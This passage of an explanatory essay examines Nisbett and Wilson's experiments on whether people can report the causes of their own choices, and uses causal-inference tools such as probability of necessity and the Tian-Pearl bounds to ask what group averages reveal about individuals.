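# Average effects in experiments and the accuracy of one person's stated reasons

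## What did Nisbett and Wilson's experiments compare, and what did they conclude?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices, evaluations and judgments. In their view, a person who explains a choice infers what would plausibly explain a choice of that kind, and mistakes the inference for an observation. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, social psychologists at the University of Michigan, reviewed earlier experiments and added a series of small new ones. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, treated their article as typical of one of the two opposed camps in the dispute over whether people's reports about their own minds have any value.

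The question mattered in practice because social scientists had for decades asked people why they bought a detergent, took up an occupation or got divorced. Some social psychologists even wanted to stop running deceptive laboratory experiments and ask people how they would respond instead. Several cognitive psychologists, however, had claimed that only the products of thinking reach consciousness. In George Miller's example, a person can give his mother's maiden name at once but cannot say how he remembered it. Nisbett and Wilson accepted this claim for memory and perception, but nobody had produced similar evidence about choice and judgment. Choice and judgment also seem different, because people who cannot explain how they remembered something will talk fluently about why they like a friend. Anyone who doubts introspection has to explain where those fluent answers come from and why they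 sometimes seem right.

Nisbett and Wilson drew three conclusions. First, people often cannot report accurately how particular stimuli affected their judgments, and their accuracy is so poor that any introspective access they have is not enough to make such reports generally reliable. Second, when people do report an effect, they may be using an implicit theory they already held to judge whether that kind of stimulus would cause that kind of response, without consulting any memory of their mental processes. Third, when a report is correct, it is because the theory happened to fit the case.

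### The form of the evidence

Most of the experiments behind these conclusions have two stages, which yield different kinds of information. The first usually has a *between-subjects design*, in which each person encounters only one level of the factor that the experimenters vary. For example, some participants hear a story about a pill and others do not. Comparing the two groups gives an *average effect*, the difference between the exposed and unexposed groups in mean response or in the share of people giving some response.

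In the second stage, the experimenters ask individual participants why they responded as they did, or whether the factor had anything to do with it. A person's *stated reason* is what they say when asked why they made a choice. It can fall short by *omission*, when the person leaves out an influence, or by *denial*, when the person says that the factor had no influence. Someone who mentions a garment's fabric but not the shelf it lay on may only have given a short answer, whereas someone who answers "no" when asked about the shelf has made a claim that could be false.

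Wilson and Nisbett (1978), in *The Accuracy of Verbal Reports about the Effects of Stimuli on Evaluation and Behavior*, reported four experiments that followed this same order. They varied parts of a situation, recorded how people responded, and then asked what effect those parts had.

### Stockings, shocks and a teacher

The stocking study grew out of a failed attempt to influence shoppers through the smell of garments, during which Nisbett and Wilson noticed an effect of position by accident. In a store, under the guise of a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most "by a factor of almost four to one". A companion study with four different nightgowns and 378 people found the same preference for items on the right.

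*Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, gives the shares from the 1978 paper as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%, from left to right. If those percentages describe the same 52 people, they correspond to 6, 9, 16 and 21 choices, so the right-most pair was chosen 3.5 times as often as the left-most. The experimenters measured how far the group's choices departed from an even split of 13 per pair, which is what one would expect if position made no difference. They had no second group that saw the stockings without positions, because that would be impossible.

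Nisbett and Wilson first asked each shopper why they had chosen that pair, and nobody mentioned its position. They then asked directly whether position could have had an effect. "Virtually all" of the shoppers said that it had not, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer, as if they had misheard the question or were dealing with a madman. Nisbett and Wilson give no count of these denials.

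Later work supports an effect of position on choices among identical goods, but the direction varies. Nakajima and colleagues cite research in which shoppers in Californian supermarkets favoured the middle row of a shelf, while in their own field studies Japanese cafeteria customers and shoppers favoured the right. In *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues retested the preference for the right-most item, and Nakajima and colleagues describe the results as mixed. An earlier experiment by Nakajima's team may explain some of the variation. They wrapped a blood-pressure cuff around one of each participant's arms, which led people to pick items with the other hand. Those using the right hand took 62% of their items from the right-most row, and those using the left hand took 63% from the left-most. Hand use may not explain the answers of Nisbett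 and Wilson's passers-by, who were stating a judgement about quality. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers look along a row from left to right and put off choosing until they have seen the later items.

In the second study, from 1966, Nisbett and Schachter examined attribution, the process by which people assign causes to their own feelings. Participants took electric shocks of steadily rising intensity. Beforehand, the experimenters gave some of them a placebo pill and told them it would cause palpitations, irregular breathing, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach, the symptoms people most often report when they receive shocks. The experimenters predicted that people who could blame the pill for these symptoms would find the shocks easier to bear. As predicted, the pill group tolerated more current, taking four times as much amperage as the group that had only the shocks to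 blame.

Afterwards an interviewer asked each member of the pill group a series of increasingly direct questions. Asked why he had taken more shock than average, a typical participant supposed that he had got used to electricity by building radios at 13 or 14. He said he hadn't thought about the pill while taking the shocks because he was too worried about them, and that it hadn't occurred to him that the pill was causing physical effects. Only 3 of 12 participants reported having made the predicted attribution. When the interviewer finally explained the hypothesis, participants typically found it interesting and thought that it probably applied to many others but not, so far as they could tell, to themselves.

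These questions differ from the one about the stockings. The interviewer asked what had passed through the participant's mind, and a participant could truthfully say that he never thought about the pill even if the story about it had made the shocks more tolerable. His "no" is strong evidence that he didn't consciously reason about his symptoms, but it amounts to a denial of influence only if the influence required such reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson knew that their colleagues' account of the mechanism might be wrong, but held that there would still be reason to doubt introspection. They argued that, whatever the mechanism, something about the manipulated stimuli had produced the difference between the groups, and the participants did not mention those stimuli at all.

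There is also little record of the interviews. The 1977 article describes them in one paragraph, as "additional unpublished data". A reader commenting on *The limits of introspection*, Yvain's later summary of this literature on the forum LessWrong, checked the 1966 article and found no mention of participants' views about the pill. The reader also asked whether the three participants who named the pill might have been the only three it affected. Nisbett and Wilson's paragraph doesn't include individual shock levels, which could settle this.

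In a similar experiment in 1970, Storms and Nisbett gave insomniacs a placebo to take before bed. Those who expected it to arouse them reported falling asleep 28% faster than on earlier nights, and those who expected it to relax them reported taking 42% longer. When asked why, they mentioned finished exams or trouble with a roommate, and almost all insisted they had forgotten about the pills after taking them.

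The teacher study is the best documented of the three because Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reported it in full in *The Halo Effect*. A halo effect is the influence of an overall impression of a person on judgments of their particular traits. The experimenters filmed two seven-minute interviews with the same man, a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a marked French accent. He was friendly and enthusiastic about student discussion in one interview, while in the other he was cold and said he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Each of 118 students watched one version, rated how much they would like him as a teacher, and then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

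Students' mean liking for him on an eight-point scale was 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most of the students who saw the warm version called his appearance and mannerisms appealing, and about half said the same of his accent. Most of those who saw the cold version found all three irritating. To check whether he had acted differently in the two interviews, perhaps by smiling more in the warm one, the experimenters showed the tapes without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between the versions. The silent tapes could not test his accent, so the experimenters had to rely on him to have kept it the same in both interviews.

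Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of the original 118 students how much their liking for the teacher had affected their ratings of his traits. In both conditions, a majority said it had no effect, and the rest split evenly between thinking it had raised their ratings and thinking it had lowered them. A separate group of 56 students said whether his traits had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said, on balance, that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

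In their review article, Nisbett and Wilson presented this as their most remarkable demonstration, in which participants "precisely inverted the true causal relationship". The fuller report supports a weaker claim. No student answered both questions, so the inversion appears only when the two groups' answers are combined. Nisbett and Wilson also wrote in the review that students who saw the warm version denied that his traits affected their liking. In the fuller report, most of these students did deny that his appearance had an effect, but on his mannerisms and accent they split about equally between "more", "less" and "no effect". Their average answer was close to zero because the opposite influences cancelled out, even though many of them reported an influence.

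Nisbett and Wilson themselves raised the possibility that the teacher's looks and accent were unattractive in their own right. If so, the students who saw the cold version would be "partly right" that these traits had lowered their liking, and the students who saw the warm version would be mistaken in thinking the traits were neutral. The experiment varied the teacher's manner but not his looks or accent, so it measured how liking affected the trait ratings but could not measure how the traits affected liking.

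### Where the stated reasons come from

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that if people do not observe the causes of their choices, they explain them using *a priori causal theories*. These are beliefs about what usually causes what, which people hold independently of the particular case. Some are explicit rules, as when a driver says he stopped because the light changed. Others come from culture or from noticing that two things go together, such as a bad round of golf and a bad mood. When people have no ready theory, they may judge whether a stimulus caused a response by how similar the two are in meaning.

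Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may have reached this answer by asking himself why people in general enjoy parties, then checking that his six worst enemies had not turned up. The check uses private information, but it doesn't let him observe what caused his enjoyment. Similarly, people may explain their choice of stocking by its knit or sheerness, rather than its place on a table, because those are the qualities they expect to make a stocking good.

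This account explains accurate reports as well as inaccurate ones. A person whom a stranger has just hit will correctly say why he dislikes the stranger, because the blow is easy to recall, it is an obvious cause of dislike, and no other cause is plausible. Nisbett and Wilson held that reports go wrong because the theories are "incorrectly applied in the particular instance", not because the theories themselves are mostly false. This claim is about single cases, but they supported it mainly with evidence about groups.

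The other experiments follow the same pattern. People did not cite memorised word pairs that had made certain answers more common, or a swinging cord that had helped them solve a puzzle. They did say that a passage from a novel contributed to the novel's effect, though removing it made no measurable difference. Nisbett and Wilson based a separate argument on comparisons with outsiders who had only read a description of the situation.

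### The authors' caveats

Nisbett and Wilson wrote that they had chosen the situations for the new studies largely because they expected participants to be wrong about them, but that the attempt had mostly failed. Most of the stimuli they expected to matter had no effect, many they expected to have no effect did matter, and in general they predicted the effects no better than the participants reported them. This partly answers the suspicion that the two experts had designed situations to mislead participants in ways they already understood. It also fits their theory, since psychologists draw on the same everyday causal beliefs as everyone else. But because they picked the situations in the hope of finding errors, the results can't be used to estimate how often people are wrong about their reasons in ordinary life.

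They also accepted that their studies "do not suffice to show that people could *never* be accurate". To show that, they wrote, an experimenter would have to interrupt a process as it happened, alert people to attend to it and coach them in introspection. Hurlburt replied that his method did all three, because it used a beep to stop people at random moments and trained them to describe what they were experiencing. He thought the kinds of task that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed did not support so general a conclusion. But his participants described their experience and did not explain its causes, so their success would not undermine the stocking result.

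The remaining caveats concern the individual answers, and they are more damaging than their brief treatment suggests. The stimuli that worked had changed responses by ratios of between two to one and four to one, and Nisbett and Wilson granted that such stimuli may often have been "merely necessary and not sufficient causes". Suppose that a shopper picks the right-most stockings both because they are on the right and because she wants something sheer and these feel sheer to her, and that she would have chosen differently if either reason were missing. If she mentions only the sheerness, her answer is incomplete but may be true. Nisbett and Wilson also conceded that participants may often have been right that some other stimulus mattered more. That concession applies to most of the cases in which participants left out an influence. They also granted that in the stocking study and some others,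 people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, whatever they privately knew. Where participants claimed an influence that the group data did not show, as with the passage from the novel, they may have been giving the answer they thought the experimenter wanted.

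## What does an average effect show about any one person?

Nisbett and Wilson wrote that the participants in their new studies were "virtually never accurate in their reports". They reached this verdict by holding people's reports against the result for the group. If a stimulus had a significant average effect, participants who called it uninfluential counted as inaccurate. Applied to one person, the reasoning runs like this:

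1. The factor changed responses on average.
2. This person encountered the factor and gave the response that it favours.
3. This person said that the factor had no influence.
4. Therefore this person was wrong.

The three premises can all be true while the conclusion is false. Premise 1 describes a group, and neither of the others establishes whether the factor changed what this person did. The conclusion requires the further premise that the factor influenced this person on this occasion, which the experiments did not test.

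The commenter on Yvain's summary pointed to this gap by wondering whether the pill in the shock study had affected only the three people who named it. The published figures allow a rough check. If the fourfold difference in current is between the two groups' means, and the other nine people in the pill group took only as much as the comparison group, then those three must have averaged 13 times as much, since nine people at 1 and three at 13 give a mean of 4. That would be a surprisingly large effect from what people were told about a pill. A large average effect can make it hard to believe that only a few people responded, but it doesn't show which people did.

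### Two responses, only one of them observed

In *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), the statistician Paul Holland explained why the missing premise is so hard to supply. He built on a model he credited to Donald Rubin, in which each person has two *potential responses*, one they would give after encountering the factor and one they would give without it. The *individual effect* is the difference between the two on a particular occasion. If a student names Tide after learning certain words, but would have named Tide anyway, the individual effect of the words is zero.

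Nobody can observe both of the student's responses, because the student has either learned the words or not. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and described two ways to address it.

One way to estimate what would have happened otherwise is to assume that nothing relevant changes over time. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on infers from the earlier darkness that the room would have stayed dark without the flick. This is reasonable if the light has not been going on and off by itself and the earlier observation does not affect the later one. The second condition often fails with people. For example, a student whom an experimenter asks twice to name a detergent will remember the first answer the second time.

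The other way is to compare groups. If exposure to the factor is random, the difference between the groups' mean responses estimates the average of the individual effects. Between-subjects experiments estimate this average well. But it describes a given individual only if the effect is the same for everyone, which Holland called the assumption of constant effect. If effects vary widely, he wrote, the average may be irrelevant to the person of interest, "no matter how carefully we estimate it". Researchers can partly check the assumption by comparing the average effect across subgroups of their sample.

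For a yes-or-no response, arithmetic can often replace that check. A person either names Tide or does not, so a cue's effect on that person can only be one, zero or minus one. If the cue raises the share of people naming Tide by ten percentage points, its effect cannot be the same for everyone. It must have led some people to name Tide but not others.

Statisticians distinguish questions about the effects of causes from questions about the causes of effects. Whether a drug raises the risk of diabetes is a question of the first kind, and a good experiment can answer it. Whether the drug caused one woman's diabetes is a question of the second kind. We already know that she took the drug and has diabetes, but not how the two are related. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, illustrated the distinction with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed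 that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to establish both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court found that the first claim was open to argument only for the highest dose, and that the second could not be established in the two cases it examined closely.

Courts sometimes settle this with a "but for" test, asking whether the woman would have developed diabetes but for the drug. A *but-for cause* of a response is a factor without which that particular response would not have occurred. Dawid and Musio point out that this test still leaves a choice of comparison, because taking 80 mg for three years can be compared with taking none, taking 40 mg, or stopping after two years. Similarly, in psychology, "Would he have said Tide without the words?" might mean without learning any words or after learning different ones.

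### "Ocean", "moon" and Tide

Nisbett and Wilson's word-pair study best illustrates how much we can learn about individuals from group data, because it reported how often people gave particular answers with and without a cue. In the study, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs and then did a word association task. Some pairs were cues meant to make particular answers more likely. For example, a student who had learned "ocean-moon" might be more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight cues raised the frequency of their target answers, on average from 10% to 20%.

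The experimenters then asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, their mothers used it, or they liked the box. When the experimenters asked specifically about the words, about a third of the students said the words had probably had an effect.

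Suppose the figures for Tide alone are exactly 10% and 20%. Here are two populations of 100 students that would each produce them.

| What the student would do | Number if the cue puts nobody off | Number if the cue puts ten off |
|---|---|---|
| Say Tide with or without the cue | 10 | 0 |
| Say Tide only with the cue | 10 | 20 |
| Say Tide only without the cue | 0 | 10 |
| Never say Tide | 80 | 70 |
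| Total saying Tide if all have the cue | 20 | 20 |
| Total saying Tide if none have the cue | 10 | 10 |

An experiment cannot distinguish these populations, however many students take part, because it measures only the totals in the last two rows. But they have different implications for a student who learned the words and said Tide. If the cue puts nobody off saying Tide, half of the 20 students who say it after learning the words would have said it anyway, whereas if the cue puts ten people off, none of the 20 would have said it without the cue.

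This share is called the *probability of necessity*. It is the proportion of people who would not have given the response without the factor, among those who encountered the factor and gave the response. Dawid and Musio call it the probability of causation, and *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) treats the two terms as essentially equivalent.

The possible values of the probability of necessity follow from the table. Let *p* be the number of students whom the cue puts off Tide. Ten students say Tide without the cue, including these *p*, so 10 − *p* say it with or without the cue. With the cue, 20 students say Tide. Of these, 10 − *p* would say it anyway, so the other 10 + *p* say it only because of the cue. The probability of necessity is therefore (10 + *p*)/20. Since *p* can be anything from zero to ten, the probability lies between 0.5 and 1.

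Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the general form of these bounds for cases in which nothing else distinguishes the people who encounter the factor from those who do not, as random assignment is meant to ensure. Let RR, the risk ratio, be the frequency of the response with the factor divided by its frequency without the factor. Then the probability of necessity, PN, satisfies

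$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{1}{RR}\right)\;\le\;PN\;\le\;\min\left(1,\;\frac{\text{share not responding without the factor}}{\text{share responding with the factor}}\right)$$

For the word pairs, RR is 2, so the lower bound is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. The ratio on the right is 90% divided by 20%, which is more than 1, so the upper bound is 1. The upper bound matters more when the response is already common. If a cue raised the frequency of a popular answer from 60% to 80%, the bounds would be 0.25 and 0.5, so at least half of the people who gave the answer after seeing the cue would have given it anyway.

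Tian and Pearl proved that the bounds are as tight as the data permit, so narrowing them requires stronger assumptions or a different kind of data. They also noted that courts have often required a risk ratio above 2 before holding a defendant responsible, because the probability of necessity must exceed one half when the ratio is that high. Dawid and Musio add that a ratio below 2 does not imply a probability below one half. The risk ratio in the word-pair study is exactly 2, the courts' threshold.

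The interval shrinks to a single value, 0.5, if the cue never stops anyone from saying Tide. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It is plausible for word pairs but not certain. A student who would otherwise have said Tide might notice the connection with the sea and avoid the answer the experimenter seemed to want, or might think of Surf, another detergent, because of the word "ocean". Such students are probably rare, so the true figure is probably nearer 0.5 than 1. The experiment did not test this judgement, which comes from general knowledge of people and detergents.

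So far each student has had a fixed answer for each situation. Suppose instead that naming a detergent is partly a matter of chance, and that the cue raised every student's chance of saying Tide from 10% to 20%. The cue then affected everyone's chances equally, but that doesn't show it made the difference to a particular answer. Imagine that each student draws a number from 1 to 100, and says Tide on 20 or below with the cue and on 10 or below without it. Of the students who said Tide with the cue, half would still have said it with the same draw and no cue, so the probability of necessity is 0.5. If they instead drew again without the cue, each would have only a 10% chance of saying Tide, so the probability would be 0.9. Both values fit the data. Dawid and Musio describe the choice of what to keep the same in the imagined alternative as "a matter of imagination rather than science". The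 same choice arises for language models that select their words by random sampling.

Knowing more about the individual can help. *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2017) explains that even the best experiments usually give only a range for the probability that a factor caused one person's response, but that measuring further variables can narrow it. Suppose that ten of the 100 students grew up in homes that used Tide, and that an experiment found that such students always say Tide, with or without the cue. None of the other 90 say it without the cue, and ten of them say it with the cue. A student from a Tide household who denied that the words had influenced his choice would then be right, but any other student who said Tide and denied the influence would be wrong.

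Nisbett and Wilson treated answers such as "My mother uses Tide" as missing the real cause. A mother's use of Tide is also the kind of fact that could show whether the cue words had made a difference to a particular student. Nisbett and Wilson could have compared the effect of the cue words on students from homes with and without Tide, but they report no such comparison.

### How many denials must have been false?

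The data can show that some students were wrong, but not which ones. Suppose that 300 students learn the words and 60 of them say Tide. At least half of these, 30 students, owe their answer to the cue. Suppose also that a third of the 60, or 20 students, acknowledge its influence when asked, while the other 40 deny it. Even if all 20 acknowledgements are correct, they account for only 20 of the 30, so at least ten students owed their answer to the cue and denied it. That is a sixth of those who said Tide and a quarter of those who denied the influence.

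This result holds no matter which students the cue affected, but it is compatible with 30 of the 40 denials being true. Each of the 40 students could hear the group's results and still reasonably maintain that his denial was one of the 30. If the cue affected all 60 students who said Tide, however, all 40 denials were false.

The minimum is higher for the reasons students gave before anyone mentioned the word pairs. Almost nobody cited a word pair, so the stated reasons for close to half of the target answers, or more, must have left out a but-for cause. Those reasons may still have been true but incomplete, like the answer of a shopper who mentions only the sheerness of her stockings.

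The calculation of false denials also assumes that Nisbett and Wilson's "third" means a third of the students who gave a target answer. But they wrote only that "approximately a third of the subjects" said the words had probably had an effect, which could mean a third of all the students, whatever they answered, or a third who acknowledged an influence on at least one of their answers. If it means a third of everyone who learned the words, then 100 of the 300 students acknowledged an influence. They might include all 60 who said Tide, so the guaranteed minimum of false denials would be zero. The 10% and 20% are also only estimates from 81 students, which makes the minimum even less certain.

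For each target word, Nisbett and Wilson did make a more precise comparison, which they called an "awareness ratio". They estimated how many students the cue had influenced by subtracting the number who gave the target answer without the cue from the number who gave it with the cue. They then divided the number of students who reported an influence by this estimate. The ratios for the eight words ranged from 0 to 244%. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that for some words nobody reported an influence, and that for others many more people reported one than "were probably influenced".

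The estimate in the denominator is the smallest number of people the cue could have influenced. In the example of 100 students, it is 20 − 10 = 10. That is correct only if the cue put nobody off saying Tide. If it put ten students off, it influenced 20 of the students who said Tide, and all 20 could truthfully report it. The awareness ratio would then be 200%, even though nobody made a false claim.

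Even a ratio of 244% is possible when every report is true. Suppose that in two groups of 100, 22 people give the target answer with the cue and 13 without it, and that all 22 report an influence. The ratio is 22 divided by 9, or 244%. If the cue stopped 13 people from giving the target answer when they otherwise would have, it produced all 22 answers and every report was true. If it stopped nobody, it produced only nine, and 13 of the 22 would have given the same answer without it. Nisbett and Wilson's "probably" is fair, since it is hard to believe that "ocean-moon" stops as many as 13 people in 100 from saying Tide. But the case for false claims then depends on that belief as well as on the ratio.

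A ratio above 100% could also occur even if every student's report were accurate. The words might make a student think of the sea and then of Tide, when he would otherwise have thought of Tide a moment later by remembering his mother's laundry. The estimate does not count him, because he would have given the same answer anyway, but he would be right to say that the words influenced him.

A low ratio is stronger evidence than a high one. If a cue really made a target answer more common and nobody reported its influence, then everyone it influenced failed to report it. But a ratio of 100% would not show that people were accurate. If ten people acknowledged the cue and it changed ten people's answers, the two groups might not overlap at all.

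### A passage with no average effect

In the word-pair study, people failed to report an influence that appeared in the group data. Nisbett and Wilson also ran studies in which people reported an influence that did not appear in the group data. In one of them, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken woman accidentally lets her baby drown in the bath. Some students read the whole extract, while others read it without a passage about the messiness of the baby's crib, a passage physically describing the baby, or both. After the students rated the extract's emotional impact, the experimenters showed them the two passages and asked what difference each had made, or would have made if they had read it.

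Including or removing either passage changed the mean rating by less than 0.10 on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who had read the crib passage said it had increased the impact. Nisbett and Wilson counted these reports as errors.

Individual effects in opposite directions could in principle have cancelled out, but for the crib passage they would have to be very unequal in size. Suppose the 86% were right, and the passage raised their ratings by one point on average. For the overall average effect to be zero, the passage must have lowered the other 14%'s ratings by an average of 86/14, or about 6.1 points, which is impossible on a scale whose ends are six points apart. If the true average effect was a rise of 0.10, their ratings would still have to fall by about 5.4 points on average, almost from the top of the scale to the bottom, and an untidy crib seems unlikely to do that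 to anyone.

The data are evidence against the claim that the passage made a large difference to most readers, but they are compatible with small differences. If the passage raised the impact by a tenth of a point for the 86% and did not change it for anyone else, the average effect would be 0.086, which is within the reported limit. A reader might also feel a slight increase in impact and still circle the same number.

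They may allow for more than that, because the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. If the four groups were equal in size, each comparison was between about 76 students who had read a passage and 76 who had not. Nisbett and Wilson did not say how widely the ratings varied. If the standard deviation was 1.5 points, a plausible figure for a seven-point scale, the margin of error on the difference was about half a point either way. The crib passage could then have raised the impact by half a point for all of the 86% and lowered it for no one, and the study might well have missed the effect.

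Readers disagreed more about the description of the baby. Of those who had read it, about 48% said it had increased the impact and about 19% said it had reduced it. If every reported effect was real and amounted to a third of a point, the average effect would be just under 0.10. The increases and decreases that readers reported already provide much of the necessary cancellation.

In another study, 90 students watched a short documentary, some of them while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their average ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. If the noise did lower a given rating for 55% of them, it would have had to raise that rating for the other 45% by an average of about 1.2 points for every point it lowered the first group's average. This is far less extreme than what the crib passage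 requires, but there would still have to be some reason why the noise made the film more interesting, or its main character more sympathetic, to those students.

The factor in the word-pair study had a real average effect, so it must have influenced somebody, and one can calculate a minimum number of people. In these cases the average effect is zero, so the factor might have influenced nobody, or it might have influenced everybody in directions that cancelled out. Showing that a reader wrongly claimed an influence therefore requires an assumption that limits how far the passage could have affected other readers in the opposite direction. For the crib passage, that assumption is easy to accept if the claimed effect is large.

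### Two cords and a pendulum

We can learn most about an individual from group results when hardly anyone gives the response without the factor and most people give it soon after encountering it. The closest case in Nisbett and Wilson's review is a problem-solving experiment from Maier's *Reasoning in Humans* (1931). Maier hung two cords from the ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. Whenever someone found an easy solution, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, Maier asked for another. He was interested in a harder solution, in which the person tied a weight to the cord in the middle of the room, swung it like a pendulum, and caught it while holding the other cord.

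Of 61 participants, 24 found the pendulum solution without help. When the others had run out of ideas, usually after at least ten minutes, Maier walked to the window and set the cord swaying slightly as he passed, without indicating that this was a hint. If that failed, he handed them a pair of pliers and said they could solve the problem with these alone. If necessary, he then repeated the first hint. With this help, 23 more found the solution, on average 42 seconds after the last hint, and 14 never did.

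Maier considered whether these 23 people had just needed more time. He compared them with 55 others, whom he gave no hints and asked to work for at least half an hour before giving up. Of those in this group who found the pendulum solution, 80% did so within the first ten minutes, so late solutions were uncommon without a hint. In the main experiment, by contrast, about half of the people who solved the problem did so after a hint.

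Maier's figures allow a rough estimate of the probability of necessity. If we generously assume that everyone still stuck would have found the solution unaided within the next 20 minutes, at a steady rate, then about 5% would have found it in any given minute. In Maier's table, 17 of the 37 people who needed help, or 46%, found it within a minute of his first setting the cord in motion. The risk ratio is therefore about 9, and the probability of necessity is at least 0.89. The assumed rate is a guess, and Maier did not assign people to the hint at random. But even if 10% would have succeeded unaided in that minute, the probability of necessity would still be at least 0.78.

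Only 4 of these 17 people said that the swaying cord had helped them. There is a 0.89 probability that at least 15 of the 17 found the solution at that moment because of the hint. If so, the hint helped at least 11 of the 13 who did not credit it. In the word-pair study, by contrast, as few as a quarter of the denials might have been false.

There is also evidence from each person's own history. On average, the 23 people who solved the problem with help had found their last easy solution more than five minutes before Maier touched the cord. After being stuck, 17 of them solved the problem within a minute of the hint. Crediting the hint treats each person's earlier failure as showing what would have happened without it, just as someone who flicks a light switch assumes the light would otherwise have stayed off. This assumes that the solution was not about to occur to them anyway. That might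 be false for one person, but it is hard to believe that it was false for most of them.

So Maier's experiment comes close to showing that the hint made the difference in individual cases. The participants' accounts are more complicated than Nisbett and Wilson's summary suggests. Seven of the 23 who solved the problem with help credited the swaying cord, the "slightly less than a third" that Nisbett and Wilson reported. Six of those seven had reached the solution in two steps, first wanting the cord to swing and then thinking of a weight. Of the 16 people who reached the solution all at once, only one credited the cord.

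Eleven of the other 15 said that Maier had been near the cord and might have moved it, but that they had paid no attention. They thought the movement ought to be a good hint, but said that if it had helped them, they had been unaware of it. They had first left out the hint and then admitted they did not know whether it had helped, and this account may have been accurate. Only four of the 15 insisted that their solution had not depended on the movement, and they said they had not seen it. Another person, who reached the solution in two steps, said she had thought of swinging the cord from the beginning. So most of the people who failed to credit the hint did not deny its influence.

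Nisbett and Wilson drew a stronger conclusion from a side experiment in which Maier twirled a weight on a cord as a decoy hint. By their account, Maier had established that the decoy was useless, yet everyone who saw it before the real hint, a swaying cord, said that the decoy had helped and denied that the swaying cord had played any role. They argued that even the people who correctly credited the swaying cord might have been guessing, since others credited a decoy just as readily.

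Maier himself claimed less. He had "limited data" that the swaying cord was "far more efficient" than the twirling weight, which does not mean the weight was useless. He then gave a small group both hints, first the twirling weight and several minutes later the swaying cord, and three of them solved the problem. All three said the twirling had helped. None mentioned the swaying, but Maier did not report that they denied its influence.

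These three people seem to have left out a but-for cause, since they found the solution only after the cord swayed. But they may still have been right about the twirling. The pendulum solution requires both a weight and a swinging cord. Someone who had recently seen a weight on the end of a cord might have been more ready to use the sway, in which case both hints were necessary, including the one they named. To find out, Maier would have needed to know how many people in the same position solved the problem after seeing only the cord sway.

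## What did the critics object, and how did Nisbett and his colleagues reply?

Nisbett and Wilson also made an *observer comparison*, in which they compared participants' answers with those of *observers*, people who had only read a description of the situation. If people can observe what causes their responses, participants should be better than observers at naming the causes. Nisbett and Wilson found that the two groups gave much the same answers, and concluded that both were drawing on the same beliefs about what usually causes what. This argument did not depend on how many people gave wrong answers.

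Several of the studies they reviewed fit this pattern. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other bystanders are present, yet their participants persistently denied that the others had influenced them. When Latané and Darley described the experiments to outsiders, the outsiders also expected bystanders to make no difference. In the *Rabbit, Run* study, students whose extract lacked the passages about the crib and the baby predicted almost exactly the effects that the other students reported. In the word-pair study, observers tended to pick out the same cues as the participants, and both groups' judgments correlated slightly negatively with the cues' actual effects.

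### Five facts about a job applicant

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows built an experiment around this comparison and published it in 1977 as *Verbal Reports about Causal Influences on Social Judgments*. Female participants read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. Nisbett and Bellows varied five facts independently. Four were details that some files included and others left out: the woman was physically attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident. The fifth was whether the participant expected to meet her or a different applicant.

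Each participant rated how much she liked the woman and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the woman seemed. She then said how the facts had affected each rating. Observers, who never saw a file, answered questions such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her. For each rating, Nisbett and Bellows compared the actual average effects of the five facts with the average effects that participants reported.

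| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with actual effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |

Nisbett and Wilson had expected participants to be accurate about intelligence, because the culture has clear rules about what makes someone seem intelligent, and inaccurate about the other ratings. Observers did just as well on intelligence, with a correlation of .98, and about as badly on the rest. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test. A correct report would count as evidence that someone was aware of an influence only if it was more accurate than the reports of observers given a general description of the situation. Because observers did just as well on intelligence, even a correlation of .94 is not evidence of awareness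 by that test.

Each of these correlations was calculated from only five pairs of averages, one for each fact, however many women took part. If we treat the five facts as a sample of all those a file might contain, a correlation of .14 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.85 to .91. Nisbett and Wilson wrote that accuracy on the three unfamiliar kinds of judgment was "literally nil", but any one of these correlations is also compatible with high accuracy. That all three were low makes high accuracy less likely, but the three results aren't independent, because they came from the same women and the same five facts.

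A single obvious influence can also be enough to produce a correlation of .94. Suppose that the credentials raise the intelligence rating by two points, and that the other four facts change it by 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.2. Participants who report the effect of the credentials correctly but reverse the direction of the other four effects will still produce a correlation of .94. Observers would also expect the credentials to raise the rating.

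### Smith and Miller's reply

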